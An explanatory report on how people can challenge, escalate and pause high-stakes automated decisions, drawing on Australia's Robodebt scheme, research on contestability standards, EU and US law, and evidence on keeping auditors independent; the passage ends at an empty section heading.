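# How high-stakes AI decisions can be challenged, escalated and paused

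## What a working challenge to an AI decision requires

Public agencies, hospitals and banks use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which patient to treat first, or who gets a loan. Some follow rules that people wrote, while others use machine learning, in which software derives rules from data. An *AI recommendation* is an AI system's output that a person or organisation uses to make a decision, sometimes by adopting it unchanged. The *operator* is the organisation that uses the system this way. A *challenge* is a formal objection that obliges someone to reconsider a decision or the system behind it. People also challenge *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, for instance when a company plans to release a model that an outside tester considers dangerous.

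Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best-documented cases of individual challenges succeeding without stopping the system. Between 2015 and 2020 the government used it to demand repayment of welfare benefits, based on a calculation that the law did not allow. The case is useful because the system was simple. It applied fixed rules, with no machine learning, and its central rule was a division sum. Anyone could see the error, and a tribunal member explained it in a written ruling, yet the department kept raising debts in the same way for another 32 months.

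### How income averaging produced debts

Australians on income support declare their earnings each fortnight, and the Social Security Act 1991 bases each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures are less detailed, giving the total an employer paid someone over a year or a stated part of one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described how the Department of Human Services used software to compare the employer's total with what the person had declared. Where the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to explain the gap online. If the person did not answer, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's income for each one. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight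 in which the average exceeded the permitted earnings. The department then raised a debt, sometimes adding a 10 per cent penalty.

A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the second half. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software averages this to A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the student earned nothing. If A$500 is above the limit for a full benefit, the software calculates a debt even though the student declared everything correctly.

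Before Robodebt, compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, the employer. The new scheme took in 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and put the burden of proof on recipients. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so averaging would predictably settle most cases by default. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

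Officials had evidence against averaging before they launched the Robodebt scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014 and found that just over 95 per cent differed. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

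### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

A recipient who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions more cheaply and informally than a court. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a tribunal member takes the place of the original official, considers all the evidence, including any the official never had, and makes a new decision.

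On 8 March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaged tax data could not by itself prove an overpayment. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt before him from fortnightly salary records, which it had legal powers to obtain. A departmental lawyer reviewed the ruling and, as the Attorney-General's Department recounts, found no error of law and no grounds for an appeal, and the department did not appeal. It generally followed the tribunal's orders in individual cases but went on averaging other people's income.

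Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, and other tribunal members did too. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with an averaged debt, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The responsible minister, Bill Shorten, gave parliament a figure of 424, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Members accepted averaging in a further 114 cases, though the Commission found that they had not considered the relevant law.

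The department benefited from secrecy. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level, and the department did not tell later tribunal members about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them. An appeal would have made the reasoning public. The department also had no system for working out what the rulings meant for the scheme. Its chief lawyer was responsible for setting one up and accepted that she had failed to do so. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, had not read Carney's decision. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 rulings the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 rulings a year per person. Volume is a poor excuse in any case, because in May 2017 Bundy had sent the chief lawyer a list of case summaries that included Carney's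 decision, with a note that there were no grounds to appeal it.

The department's better argument was that tribunal members disagreed, so no single ruling settled the law. But an operator in that position can ask a court to settle it. The Federal Court later observed, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them.

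Two recipients finally took the question to that court in 2019. In the first case, Madeleine Masterton's, the department used other evidence to recalculate her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further proof of steady earnings. The department settled the second case, Deanna Amato's, with a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. iTnews reported that the government offered victims another A$475 million in September 2025. Officials had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion,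 but the scheme made a net loss of about A$565 million.

### Four requirements

The case suggests that a route for challenging an automated decision needs someone entitled to object, evidence the system does not control, a reviewer who can reach a different decision, and authority that binds the operator.

Legal rights to contest a decision vary considerably between countries. Under Robodebt, anyone with a debt could go to the tribunal, but the department's notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt. People had to work out for themselves that it had used averaging before they could object to that method, and nobody was entitled to an answer about it. When the Australian Council of Social Service, the peak body for community services, wrote to the minister about averaging in December 2016, he acted on some of its practical complaints but did not change the use of averaging.

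Payslips and employers' fortnightly records provided evidence for single debts. They are a *separate evidence channel*, a source that the system neither produces nor can alter and that does not share its main causes of error. The two departments held the telling evidence about the method as a whole, which was the 2014 comparison and the 2014 legal advice. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017, officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice and then supplied it with a false explanation. He reported that April that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two former officials, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.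 According to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, the commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

The tribunal could reach a different answer, and in hundreds of cases it did. This was the soundest part of the route, but its weakness was that the government decided whether members kept their posts. In September 2017 Carney learned that it would not renew his. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Still, a working challenge needs an *independent reviewer*, meaning one who does not depend on the system's owner for pay, career or information.

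Until the Federal Court cases, nobody hearing a challenge to Robodebt had authority over its method. A tribunal order bound the department only in the case at hand. The legislation also required the head of Social Services to apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody enforced this.

Dishonesty, which no procedure can cure, explains only part of the failure. It accounts fairly well for what happened with the Ombudsman's investigation, but the department could set aside the tribunal's reasoning without lying to anyone, by obeying each order and moving on to the next debt. This gap remained after the scheme ended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that Social Services announced in October 2024 that it would review a different group of debts according to its own reading of the law, although a tribunal ruling two months earlier had cast doubt on that reading.

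### One decision or the whole system

A person can challenge a single decision (a *case-level challenge*) or the continued use of the method behind it (a *system-level challenge*). The student in the example above could win a case-level challenge with payslips. To show that averaging fails in general, someone has to recalculate a sample of debts from fortnightly records and count the differences. The department did roughly this in 2014 but did not disclose the results.

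Successful challenges to individual decisions amount to a challenge to the whole system only if someone compiles them. The people who object are also an unrepresentative sample, because those who never open the letter about their decision never reach a tribunal. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission concluded that each person's right to seek review could do nothing against a system-wide failure. Its recommendations included having the departments track significant tribunal rulings, the tribunal publish them, and a public body audit automated decisions. Individual challenges remain necessary because a generally sound method can still produce the wrong decision for one person.

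Three kinds of people bring challenges, and all three did so in Robodebt. The person affected knows facts that the operator does not, such as which months she worked, but usually sees only her own case. An outside reviewer, such as an ombudsman, an auditor or a specialist who tests AI models, can look across many cases if the operator hands over the material. An insider is often the first to know about a problem. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, told her supervisor and then her directors that the process was missing information needed to calculate debts properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

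Taylor used *escalation*, which means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more authority or more independence. Each person she wrote to had more authority than the last, but none was more independent, because they were all responsible for the scheme. When a frontier developer decides to release a model, no member of the public receives a letter to appeal against, so challenges depend mostly on the outside reviewer and the insider, and nearly every challenge is system-level.

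### Restricting, pausing and signing off

An operator that accepts a challenge to its system can restrict or pause the system rather than shut it down. A *restriction* limits what the system may do. The minister imposed one in November 2019, when he ended debts based solely on averaging while the rest of the scheme continued until June 2020. A *pause* temporarily stops a system's use, release or training until stated conditions are met. The conditions matter because a system can otherwise resume with the same problem. From February to August 2017, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review, then resumed it without resolving the legal problem. The people who can show that a system should stop may not be the ones with the power to stop it.

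Many operators respond to criticism by having an employee approve each output, as the minister did. From February 2017, an officer had to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, somewhere between 52 and 66 per cent of debts still involved averaging over the three financial years from mid-2017.

One danger of such sign-offs is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Experiments on human review measure how well people resist it. The Robodebt figures point to a simpler problem. The officers worked under the department's own rule, and following it to an averaged figure produced an unlawful debt however alert they were. A person who sees only the data the system used, applies the same rule and answers to the same managers will tend to repeat its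 errors. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. A signature counts as an independent check only if the signer has other evidence and real freedom to refuse. With machine learning, the signer may not even be able to find the rule, and the Royal Commission warned that more complex AI would make it harder to understand where a failure arose.

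Anyone designing a process for challenging AI decisions starts by deciding who may object and on what grounds, and then chooses a reviewer independent of the operator. Before judging a contested decision, the reviewer needs access to the system and evidence from outside it. Insiders who report problems need protection, and someone must have a duty to act on their reports. Unresolved concerns go to a person with the power to pause the system, under conditions for stopping and restarting it that the operator set in writing beforehand.

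## Deciding who may object and on what grounds

A procedure for challenging AI decisions has to define who may object, known as *standing*, and on what grounds. Narrow rules keep the caseload small but can exclude objections to a whole method, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Wider rules allow those objections but may bring in more cases than reviewers have time to read.

### Who objects, and to what

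Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied who objects in practice in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). They gathered 87 candidate disputes from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms), two earlier academic studies and press coverage. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases showed no new kinds of objector, target or response.

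In the table of 43 disputes, public-interest groups took part in 31, affected individuals in 26, professional bodies, unions or employees in 14, and regulators in 12. Individuals acted without any such ally in only two disputes. In one, an airline passenger won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot gave misleading information about fares. In the other, a customer sued McDonald's over data from its drive-through voice system and won nothing of substance.

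Some objectors disputed a system's output, as the passenger did. Others objected to how a system was designed, as with the Dutch childcare-benefits system, which counted foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. Others opposed using the software for a particular purpose, however accurate it was. In 2019, 26 Bay Area organisations campaigned to ban San Francisco's city government from using facial recognition, and the city's Board of Supervisors passed the ban by eight votes to one.

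Who may object should depend on whether the objection is to a system's output, its design or its use. The affected person is well placed to dispute an output, while representative groups, regulators and professionals who work with the system are better placed to dispute its design. At Stanford, staff protested in 2020 against a vaccine-distribution algorithm that had set aside seven of the first 5,000 doses for junior doctors, and the university dropped it that year. People may object to a use before the system has decided anything about anyone, and a rule that allows objections only from those already harmed would exclude them.

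Most objections to frontier developers are of this last kind, and few of the objectors have formal standing. The collection includes a hunger strike against Anthropic and the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, neither of which led to a substantive change. Employees had more leverage at Google, where their protests ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract.

### Enough to start a review, enough to overturn a decision

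The operator also has to decide how strong an objection must be. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. An operator that applies the overturn standard at the outset, as Robodebt came close to doing, makes people prove that a decision should be reversed before anyone will review it.

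In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its automated system calculates that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the bank's record shows a monthly income of €4,000 and debt payments of €1,800, a ratio of 45 per cent. Given the rest of her application, the system would approve a ratio of up to 40 per cent. But €400 of the recorded payments is for a car loan she has already paid off, so her true ratio is 35 per cent.

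The bank might send Aisha a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change in the data would have changed the result. It could truthfully write that she would have been approved with an income of €4,500, since €1,800 is 40 per cent of €4,500, but she would learn nothing about the car loan from this. It could also truthfully write that she would have been approved with a ratio of 40 per cent, and if she knows her own ratio, she will see that something is wrong. Many such statements are true of any refusal, and the bank chooses which one to send. Huang and Grote point to a simpler way to catch this kind of error, which is to show applicants the record and ask them to confirm it. A useful notice of refusal would therefore include the data as well as the reason.

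The message about income gives Aisha *recourse*, a way to get a different answer next time by changing her circumstances. Seeking recourse means treating the refusal as correct. To contest it, she has to claim that the bank was wrong, which requires different facts. Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, but some of the strongest grounds for objecting concern things they cannot easily change, such as ethnicity or sex. A counterfactual showing that she would have been approved with a different ethnicity and nothing else changed could start a review and might be enough to overturn the refusal. But ruling out discrimination also requires checking combinations of characteristics, because a model can treat white men differently from everyone else even where changing an applicant's ethnicity or sex alone would not alter the decision. The number of combinations grows exponentially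 with the number of characteristics.

### A formal account

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the difference mathematically. Let *y* be 1 if Aisha would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision that matches *y* is *normatively correct*, but nobody can observe *y* when she applies. The most the bank could know is *p(x)*, the probability of repayment given her true features *x*. Approving whenever *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*, set by how much risk the bank accepts, is *epistemically correct*. In practice the bank has only an estimated model, *p̂*, and recorded features, *x̃*, so it approves when *p̂(x̃)* exceeds *τ*.

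A decision is epistemically contestable if the bank's answer differs from the one that *p(x)* would give, and normatively contestable if it differs from *y*. Both definitions use the bank's own aims as the standard, so an applicant who thinks those aims are unjust needs other grounds for objecting. Recourse means changing *x*, and ideally *y*, until the bank approves, whereas contesting corrects the decision without requiring the applicant to change.

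The three researchers prove that several common explanation methods, even when combined with sound common sense, establish only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near a person's data. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise Aisha's chance of approval. This apparent fault may affect only applicants slightly different from her, in which case her own refusal could still be correct. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so the finding hardly distinguishes her case from anyone else's. It falls well short of the overturn standard, and an operator could reasonably doubt that it meets the triggering standard.

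Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the record. If Aisha proves that the car loan is closed, and the bank's system approves the corrected application, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model.

Another is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so the bank could have ended up with any of many similarly accurate models. Suppose it trains 100 of them on the same data and 30 approve Aisha. Either those 30 are wrong about her or the other 70 are, so a model drawn at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. That is not the probability that this particular refusal was a mistake, and 70 of the models would also refuse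 her. Multiplicity on this scale therefore seems to justify reviewing a decision, but is only weak grounds for reversing it.

The remaining kind is *overruling evidence*, information the model has no field for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence would not increase a bank's wrong decisions on average if the bank made the best possible use of it. But the bank's model cannot process the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

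### A right to test the system

Aisha can prove with a letter from the car-loan company that her debt is gone, but she cannot show from outside the bank that the debt determined the bank's decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes three *evidentiary rights* to address this problem: to verify the inputs, to compare one's treatment with that of similar people, and to test the system with altered inputs. Anyone facing an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same model. They could then submit up to 50 variations and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internals.

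Aisha would remove the car loan and see the refusal change to an approval. She might then put the loan back and change her age or her name. Under Stewart's proposal, she would have grounds for appeal if a change reversed the outcome or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. For someone within 10 points of the threshold, a shift of more than five points would be enough, as would three or more changes whose effects fit a known pattern of discrimination. The bank would then have to justify the difference, but the refusal would not be overturned automatically. In Huang and Grote's terms, this is a triggering standard, and Stewart expects regulators to adjust its numbers.

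With enough queries, people could reconstruct a model or learn to game it. A cap on queries reduces that risk, but Huang and Grote, who suggest a similar scheme, concede that it also lowers the chance of finding a fault. Many applicants will not know what to test, so Huang and Grote recommend case workers who do. Operators could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the live system, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties to address this.

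In support, Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025. Complainants with access to at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without. Stewart accepts that this cannot show that access causes success, since lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove. The coding is also a problem because Stewart, the only coder, recorded partial access in borderline cases whenever complainants could state a specific, testable claim about the system, which comes close to measuring the strength of the case. Six failed suits against online platforms are counted as having had full access, although the courts dismissed some of them, including *Force v. Facebook*, before the parties exchanged evidence. A second tally also gives 13 finished cases without access, not 11. Aisha's situation is therefore better support for testing than these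 figures are.

### What the law offers now

Aisha's main protection in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An operator relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not specify what a challenge must contain or when it should succeed, which leaves operators to set both standards.

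Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. The agency could once argue that it had decided nothing, while the lender argued that a person had made the decision. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held in December 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant can therefore contest such a score with the agency.

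Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so Aisha's bank might comply by sending her the unhelpful sentence about earning €4,500. Article 15 of the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of her data, and she would do better to request that and look for the car loan.

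Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy, but the Court did not accept this as a reason for refusing outright. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance by excluding access as a rule. Trade secrecy can therefore limit what Aisha reads, but it cannot keep the material from the authority or court. She may wait a long time for a decision, and its quality depends on whether the authority has staff who understand the model.

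Even so, this is better than what happened in Idaho, where the state claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. According to Pi and colleagues, the claimants overcame that claim by arguing that the state had denied them a fair procedure. They secured a replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began.

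The EU's AI Act adds two routes. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Complainants need no personal stake, so a consumer group could use this route to challenge the design of a lender's system. The authority must take complaints into account but need not give the complainant a ruling. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, to act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. The Office may order operators to give it access to those systems and explain them. Under Article 89, companies that build products on general AI models may complain about those models.

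Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III, including credit scoring. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for operators, notes that the right applies even when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. But Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reconsidered.

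It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps a general start date of 2 August 2026, and both articles fall under it. But it postpones the main rules for Annex III systems, including the provision that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. A bank can argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The postponed rules also include the duty to tell people that an operator is using such a system on them, so applicants may not know there is anything to ask about. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm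 Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and lets consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, but it gives them no way to test whether a correction would change the result. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, lets people question the result of automated profiling that significantly affects them, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. Where feasible, they can also learn what they could do to get a different decision in future, so the provision covers both contesting and recourse. Unlike Article 22, it specifies a ground for objecting and what must happen when that ground is met. The act would not help Aisha, however, because it exempts banks, and only the state's attorney general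 can enforce it.

### How organisations resist, and what objectors win

Trade secrecy is one of several defences that organisations used in the 43 disputes Pi and colleagues collected. Organisations relied on some form of secrecy in 16 cases and defended the system on its merits in 20. Arkansas officials, for example, called their method of allocating home care "much more objective" than human assessors. Organisations also denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to block the challenge, and made small concessions while delaying larger ones.

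An operator can state in advance who answers for software it has bought and whether an objector must use one route before another. Both questions have been argued in court. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because its customers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected the argument, though the case continues. Arkansas argued that care recipients had to exhaust their administrative appeals before going to court, and it also lost on that point.

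Organisations abandoned the contested system or practice in 16 of the disputes. In seven, people received compensation or recovered what they had lost, while six produced a symbolic response or nothing. Sixteen disputes were still ongoing in some respect, and the categories overlap. Results came fastest where the harm was obvious and a replacement was available. In 2020, for example, the UK government dropped algorithmic exam grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

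These counts are not success rates, because Pi and colleagues searched for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", relied on public sources and chose cases for their variety. Their collection leaves out objections that operators quietly settled or ignored, and people who never learned that a system had assessed them. The collection also cannot show that a group's support improves an objector's chances, since groups may choose the stronger cases.

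An operator can collect some of the missing evidence itself. If it logs every objection, including those it rejects for lack of standing or grounds, it can reopen a random sample of the rejected ones. If the decisions they challenged turn out to be wrong about as often as those challenged in accepted objections, its standard for triggering a review is too strict. When hardly anyone objects, the operator can contact a random sample of the people it decided against and ask whether they knew they could object.

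## Choosing an independent reviewer

An operator can usually find someone to review a challenge, but finding someone who loses nothing by upholding it is harder. Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, for example, depended on the government to keep his post. "Independent" is too vague to check, but an outsider can check who appointed the reviewer, who pays them, who can dismiss them, who controls what they see, and where they expect to work next.

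### Five things to check

An operator that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. If it also pays the reviewer, it can set the fee after seeing the report, or quietly give the next contract to someone else. Fixing the fee in advance prevents only the first. Declining to renew a reviewer's term is a form of dismissal, as Carney discovered, so one long term protects a reviewer better than several short ones.

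It is easy to overlook who controls the information a reviewer sees, because contracts rarely mention it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman worked for neither of the departments behind Robodebt, but officials could still mislead him. A reviewer should be able to say which documents they requested, which they received, and who chose the cases they examined.

The reviewer's next job is the hardest of the five to check in advance. People who test advanced AI models may hope to work for the companies that build them. An operator can publish where its past reviewers went to work and agree not to hire a current reviewer for some years, but that reviewer may still want a job elsewhere in the industry.

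### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed several of these conditions at once. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

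The scheme had safeguards that would look respectable in a company's AI policy. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

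The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched these repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

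Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules. Auditors working under those rules had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-checks found levels above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

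About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This finding is less certain than the one about false reports, because several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

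The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, if auditors earned a higher fee but nobody repeated their readings, a plant could still bribe them for a clean report.

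### What carries over to AI

Operators could copy most of this for decisions about individuals. For example, several banks could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers at random and has a second team decide a sample of the same files without seeing the first answers. If a reviewer upheld 95 of 100 refusals and the second team upheld only 80 of the same 100, the fund would have a reason to look at that reviewer's work, and perhaps to stop assigning them cases.

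The method works less well for decisions about releasing frontier models. The colleges could repeat a reading because boiler smoke contains a measurable concentration of particles. But two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and may never learn who was right. A back-check can catch an evaluator who skipped a test or misreported the result, but not a badly designed test, which would mislead both teams in the same way.

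Random assignment also needs a pool of reviewers. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a randomly assigned evaluator would keep being assigned to the same clients and might still worry about offending them. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, whereas an AI evaluator's report may change nothing unless it reaches someone who can delay the release.

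### How much distance the stakes require

Gujarat's auditors were separate companies from the plants, which would satisfy many definitions of independence. IEC 61508 also grades independence by organisational separation. It is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down an overheating boiler, and it requires an independent assessment of whether such a system is safe enough. The assessor must at least be a separate person with no direct responsibility for the work, and may have to come from a separate department or organisation if a failure could cause greater harm.

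| Possible result of a failure | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Separate person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Separate person or department |
| Several deaths | Separate department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is appropriate if the design is complex or new, or if the organisation has little experience with similar designs. A companion table, reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, covers the design and construction of the safety system. It uses *safety integrity levels*, which grade from 1 to 4 how dependable the system must be.

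The standard was not written for machine learning, and *AI at work* (2021) noted that it did not yet consider the specifics of AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that engineers could still set integrity levels for AI in the usual way, since they treat any controller as a black box when they work out what its failure could do. The three examples below are illustrative, and they extend a scale meant for physical injuries to cover other harms.

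A mortgage refusal like Aisha's causes financial harm that the bank can reverse, so a colleague who had no part in the decision could reasonably review it. If Aisha objects to the lending model itself, a department outside lending would be a better choice, because the possible harm extends to every applicant the model has scored.

A hospital might use AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A fault could kill several people before anyone noticed the pattern, so the reviewer should come from at least a separate department. If the hospital has never used such a system before, the reviewer should probably come from a separate organisation, such as a university or another hospital.

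A frontier developer might be preparing to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Because very many people could die, the scale would require a reviewer from a separate organisation. *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron, explains that an in-house unit can qualify if it has its own management and resources. The developer could therefore try to give the job to its own safety division, even though the head of that division might answer to the chief executive who wants the release and own shares that would rise in value after it. The scale measures distance on an organisation chart, so anyone using it still has to ask about pay, dismissal and other influences on the reviewer.

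### Competence and influence

A distant reviewer may also know too little about the system or lack the standing to change it. American bank regulators addressed this problem in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of mathematical models. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. SR 11-7 said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

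On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new text keeps effective challenge and describes the people who carry it out as having appropriate expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing and influence "to effect any change".

A reviewer's past work can show both expertise and influence. A competent reviewer can usually point to a serious fault they found in a comparable system and explain how they found it. A reviewer has influence if the operator has changed, delayed or withdrawn something because they objected. If that has never happened, either the systems were unusually good or the operator gave the reviewer's objections little weight.

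The revised guidance is a weak basis for demanding any of this. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are changing rapidly. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators planned to request information about AI models, including these two kinds. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, so a bank's equivalent of Robodebt's averaging would probably not be covered.

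The guidance also differs from IEC 61508 on independence. It says the quality of a validation (checking that a model performs as expected) depends on rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This makes some sense, since a well-informed colleague may find faults that a consultant would miss. But outsiders can see how a bank is organised more easily than how rigorous its validation is, and expertise does not protect a reviewer from pressure. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, but they still invented readings.

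### The adviser that did not read the reports

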